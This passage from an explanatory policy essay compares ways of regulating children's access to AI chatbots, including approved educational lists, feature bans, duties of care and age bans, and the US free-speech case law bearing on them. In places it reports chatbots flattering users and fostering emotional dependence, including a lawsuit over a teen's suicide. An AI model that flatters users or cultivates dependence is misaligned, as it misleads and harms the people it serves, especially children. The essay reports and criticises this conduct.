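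The fall in parents' awareness is more worrying, though eSafety found it only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. A child using a chatbot she isn't supposed to have may be less willing to tell her mother that it said something frightening. A purpose rule would be safer if it penalised only companies, as the Australian ban does, and if children were told clearly that they wouldn't be in trouble.

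### When homework leads to confiding

Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a fact sheet supporting New York's bill, suggests that an educational purpose may itself create a risk. It argues that children who first use a chatbot for schoolwork and later turn to personal matters are more likely to see its replies as advice from a trusted friend. The fact sheet cites no particular study for this, but the claim is plausible, because a child who has had months of correct help with fractions has some reason to trust what the chatbot says about her friends.

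If this is correct, approving a product as educational could make it more persuasive on subjects that nobody approved. Parents might also supervise it less. The composite definition of educational AI partly addresses this by forbidding the product from presenting itself as a friend and requiring it to stay on its subject. A purpose rule based on a label would make the problem worse.

### A child's right to information

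Besides a right to schooling, the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children the freedom to seek and receive "information and ideas of all kinds" through media of their choice (Article 13) and a right to play (Article 31). It also asks governments to ensure that children have access to material from a variety of sources (Article 17). An approved list of only educational products would be hard to reconcile with these provisions, since a child may want a chatbot to explain a news story or invent a silly game.

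Article 13 of the Convention allows restrictions that are provided for by law and necessary for aims such as public health or respect for other people's rights. Article 17 also encourages guidelines to protect children from harmful material. A government would therefore have a stronger case for barring an AI girlfriend than for barring an AI joke-teller that no one had yet approved. The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it, so American companies would rely on the First Amendment instead.

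### Why broadcasting was a special case

American law let the FCC require educational programmes partly because broadcasters use a scarce public resource. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), a Pennsylvania station had broadcast an attack on a journalist and refused him free time to reply. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule that stations must offer airtime to people they had attacked. The Court reasoned that there were far more would-be broadcasters than frequencies, so the government could require licence holders to serve the public, and the rights of viewers and listeners came before the station's.

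Even so, the Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor broadcasts, and the First Amendment still protects stations. This helps explain why the FCC deferred to stations on what counted as educational.

The argument in *Red Lion* doesn't easily support a purpose rule for AI, because it relied on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, which chatbots don't need. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court declined to apply the special treatment of broadcasting to the internet. An approved list would also be more restrictive than the Children's Television Act, because it would bar products, while the Act didn't take any programmes off the air.

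### Sorting speech by its purpose

American courts are most suspicious of laws that treat speech differently because of its content. Such a law normally has to pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do. It must serve a compelling government interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.

*Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) shows how a distinction based on purpose can trigger this test. An Arizona town let people put up large signs expressing ideas for as long as they liked, but signs directing people to an event had to be small and come down soon afterwards. A church without its own building used such signs to announce where it would hold services. The Supreme Court struck down the rules as content-based. It said a law can be content-based if it defines speech "by its function or purpose", as well as by subject.

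*City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) narrowed that statement. Austin restricted digital signs that advertised something elsewhere, but not signs for a business on the same site. An official had to read a sign to know which rule applied, yet the Court treated the distinction as one about location. It added that a rule based on purpose can still be a disguised way of singling out a subject.

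A rule that lets children use a chatbot for help with fractions but not for friendship looks closer to *Reed*, because an official would have to examine what the chatbot talks about. A ban on sending children messages at bedtime, by contrast, looks closer to *Austin* because it applies regardless of the message's content. A more exact definition of education would reduce loopholes but make it more obvious that the law depends on content.

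Pre-approval adds another difficulty. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before their release only if it decided quickly, bore the burden of proving that the First Amendment didn't protect a film, and gave the distributor a prompt hearing in court. If those conditions apply to chatbots, a regulator that took a year to approve a harmless diary app would probably fail to meet them.

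These obstacles remain even when a law is meant to protect children. California banned the sale of violent video games to minors, but the Supreme Court struck down the law in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). It held that a state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. It also found that the state's studies showed a correlation between violent games and aggression, but not that the games caused it.

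That standard of evidence would also be a problem for rules about companion chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) reports little scientific evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across a whole population, though a growing number of studies find a correlation.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) is more helpful to legislators. Texas required websites to check users' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Court applied a more lenient test and upheld the law, because minors have no right to that material and the check burdened adults only incidentally. A state could use this reasoning to keep sexual roleplay from children, but it doesn't obviously extend to nonsexual companionship, such as a chatbot asking a lonely boy about his day.

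Lower courts ruled differently in 2026 on laws restricting children's use of social media. In February, a federal judge temporarily blocked a Virginia law that limited under-16s to one hour a day by default, finding that the industry was likely to win its First Amendment challenge (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). In June, a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors on social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, a collection of posts critical of such laws, link that decision to *Paxton* and complain that approval of age checks is spreading well beyond pornography.

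### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

All this assumes that the First Amendment covers what chatbots write. A lawsuit against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, came closest to testing this. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had long been attached to one of the company's characters, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She allowed claims about defects in the app's design to proceed, but she also let the company argue that its users had a right to receive the output.

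The case settled before the court gave a final answer. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* explains that technology companies compare chatbots to video games and to the choices social media companies make about which posts to show. Courts have protected both. Some AI researchers reply that a language model strings words together without meaning to communicate anything.

In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI's answers should have constitutional protection, mainly because the government could otherwise decide which answers AI may give. That worry applies directly to an approved list, since a government that can limit children to approved subjects could leave out contraception or the history of slavery.

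The newest rulings concern related technologies. In August 2026 a California judge refused to block a state law against addictive feeds, holding that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of a minor's own interests and not speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacks the decision for protecting a company's choice to remove a post but not its choice to recommend one. A state might argue that a flattering chatbot is also a mirror, but the comparison is imperfect because a feed arranges other people's posts while a chatbot writes new sentences.

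A ban on one plainly harmful function of AI is much easier to defend than a ban on every function that isn't educational, and one such ban has also survived its first court challenge. Musk's company xAI asked a federal judge in 2026 to stop Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes sexualised images of people. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge refused because the state has an interest in protecting the public from such images.

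Courts may soon say more about how the First Amendment applies to conversations with AI. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University argues that it doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Until judges settle the question, an approved list covering children's own phones would be a serious legal risk. Schools have much more freedom because they choose materials for their own lessons.

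### Three other kinds of rule

Legislators who want to avoid these problems could use a feature rule, a general duty to prevent harm or an age ban. The table compares these three options with a purpose rule.

| Rule | How clear is it? | How could people evade it? | What can a regulator check? | What do children lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose rule | "Educational" is vague unless the law spells out design, subject and results | A company relabels its product or registers a very broad subject | Labels and subject limits easily, learning only with trials | Everything not on the list |
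| Feature rule | Clear for bedtime messages, vague for flattery | A company invents a feature that the law doesn't mention | Test accounts can reveal many banned features | Some useful features, such as a history tutor that speaks as Lincoln |
| Duty to prevent harm | Vague until courts or regulators decide cases | A company documents precautions that don't work | Precautions are visible, but causes of harm are hard to prove | Little, unless companies block sensitive subjects |
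| Age ban | Clear about age, less so about which products it covers | Children give a false age or borrow an account | Whether age checks exist and how often they fail | Every product the ban covers |

A rule that restricts specific features doesn't have to define education, but it may have to define flattery. New York bans flattery, California restricts "excessive" praise, and AB 1064 would have banned "excessive sycophancy", which it defined as putting a user's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. The bill's opponents asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. The Business Council gave a more ordinary example, a tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer".

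In some subjects, it is easier to test whether a product flatters children than whether it educates them. An inspector could send Fraction Friend, the hypothetical mathematics tutor, a hundred correct answers and a hundred wrong ones. If it praised both equally, the inspector would know that the praise did not depend on whether the answers were right. The test is much less useful for poems, because reasonable teachers disagree about how good a poem is.

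Ambrose thinks legislators shouldn't regulate sycophancy at all, because people disagree about what is polite and what is flattery. The report cites a study in *Science* which found that users preferred sycophantic models even when the advice was bad, and treats this as evidence that people want affirming language. But the finding also suggests that competition won't remove flattery, because a company that made its chatbot more candid might lose users to less candid rivals, and children are even less likely than adults to choose a chatbot that tells them they are wrong.

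Rules about "companionship" have a different weakness, because a precise definition is easier to evade and a broad one covers products that nobody meant to regulate. AB 1064 borrowed the three-part definition in New York's 2025 companion law. A company could have escaped it by dropping any one part, for example by having the chatbot wait for the child to mention her feelings first. California's phrase about "social needs" is harder to escape, but it may cover a friendly tutor. Definitions of education involve the same trade-off.

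ARI's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* aims to keep chatbots available to minors but have them avoid acting like people. Somebody would still have to decide whether "I'm sorry you had a bad day" is ordinary courtesy or pretended feeling. If they decided wrongly, the child would lose one sentence, whereas a wrong decision under a purpose rule about what counts as education could leave her without the tutor altogether.

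A duty to prevent harm deals best with new products. Nobody would have to decide in advance whether a talking diary is educational or a companion, because its maker would be responsible for the harm it could reasonably prevent. The federal KIDS Act, which passed the House of Representatives in June 2026, includes such a duty for the design of online services. States can already use general consumer law after harm occurs, and eight of them sued OpenAI in October, according to the Associated Press.

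The difficulty is then defining "harm". Ambrose warns that companies unsure of its meaning will block useful information about eating disorders, suicide or sexuality to avoid lawsuits. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples, but detailed examples gradually turn the duty into a feature rule. Families would also have to wait for courts to decide the first cases, and some children would be hurt in the meantime.

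Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* describes another version, a duty of loyalty, which would stop companies from building a chatbot that makes users emotionally dependent. This aim is narrower than preventing all harm, but somebody would still have to tell dependence from a strong liking, perhaps by checking whether the chatbot discourages a child from leaving or from seeing her friends.

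An age ban looks like the simplest rule. The Washington Examiner's *Ban AI chatbots for children* argues that the deeper issue is whether minors should have chatbots at all. It mocks Meta for borrowing the film industry's PG-13 rating, which the Motion Picture Association demanded that the company stop using. A complete ban would remove the need to argue about such labels, but it would also take away AI tutors and make Newsom's objection much stronger.

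Most proposals therefore ban only AI companions, which they have to define. A Senate committee unanimously approved one such bill, the GUARD Act, in April 2026. Even a ban on all chatbots would have to specify whether it covers the AI answers in a search engine or a talking character in a game.

Other kinds of rule tend to rely on purpose in their exceptions. New York's feature rule exempts narrow customer-service bots, AB 1064 would have done the same, and the GUARD Act exempts chatbots limited to a few subjects. Ambrose opposes age bans but wants the law to distinguish AI companions from general assistants, and praises a bill that leaves out the chatbots on shopping sites. Misjudging a product's purpose usually matters less in an exception than in an approved list, because a tutor that fails to qualify for the exception can stay on the market if it drops the banned features.

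A purpose rule addresses a harm that feature rules and duties of care leave out, the damage to children's social development that Brookings lists. A chatbot could be honest, avoid flattery and never claim to have feelings, and a child might still spend every evening talking to it instead of seeing friends. Limiting the child to a mathematics tutor would probably prevent this, since few children want to talk about mathematics for hours. California's SB 1119 instead uses time limits, which are easy to check and don't require a definition of education. But a child can get round them with a second account, and the Virginia ruling suggests that companies will challenge them in court.
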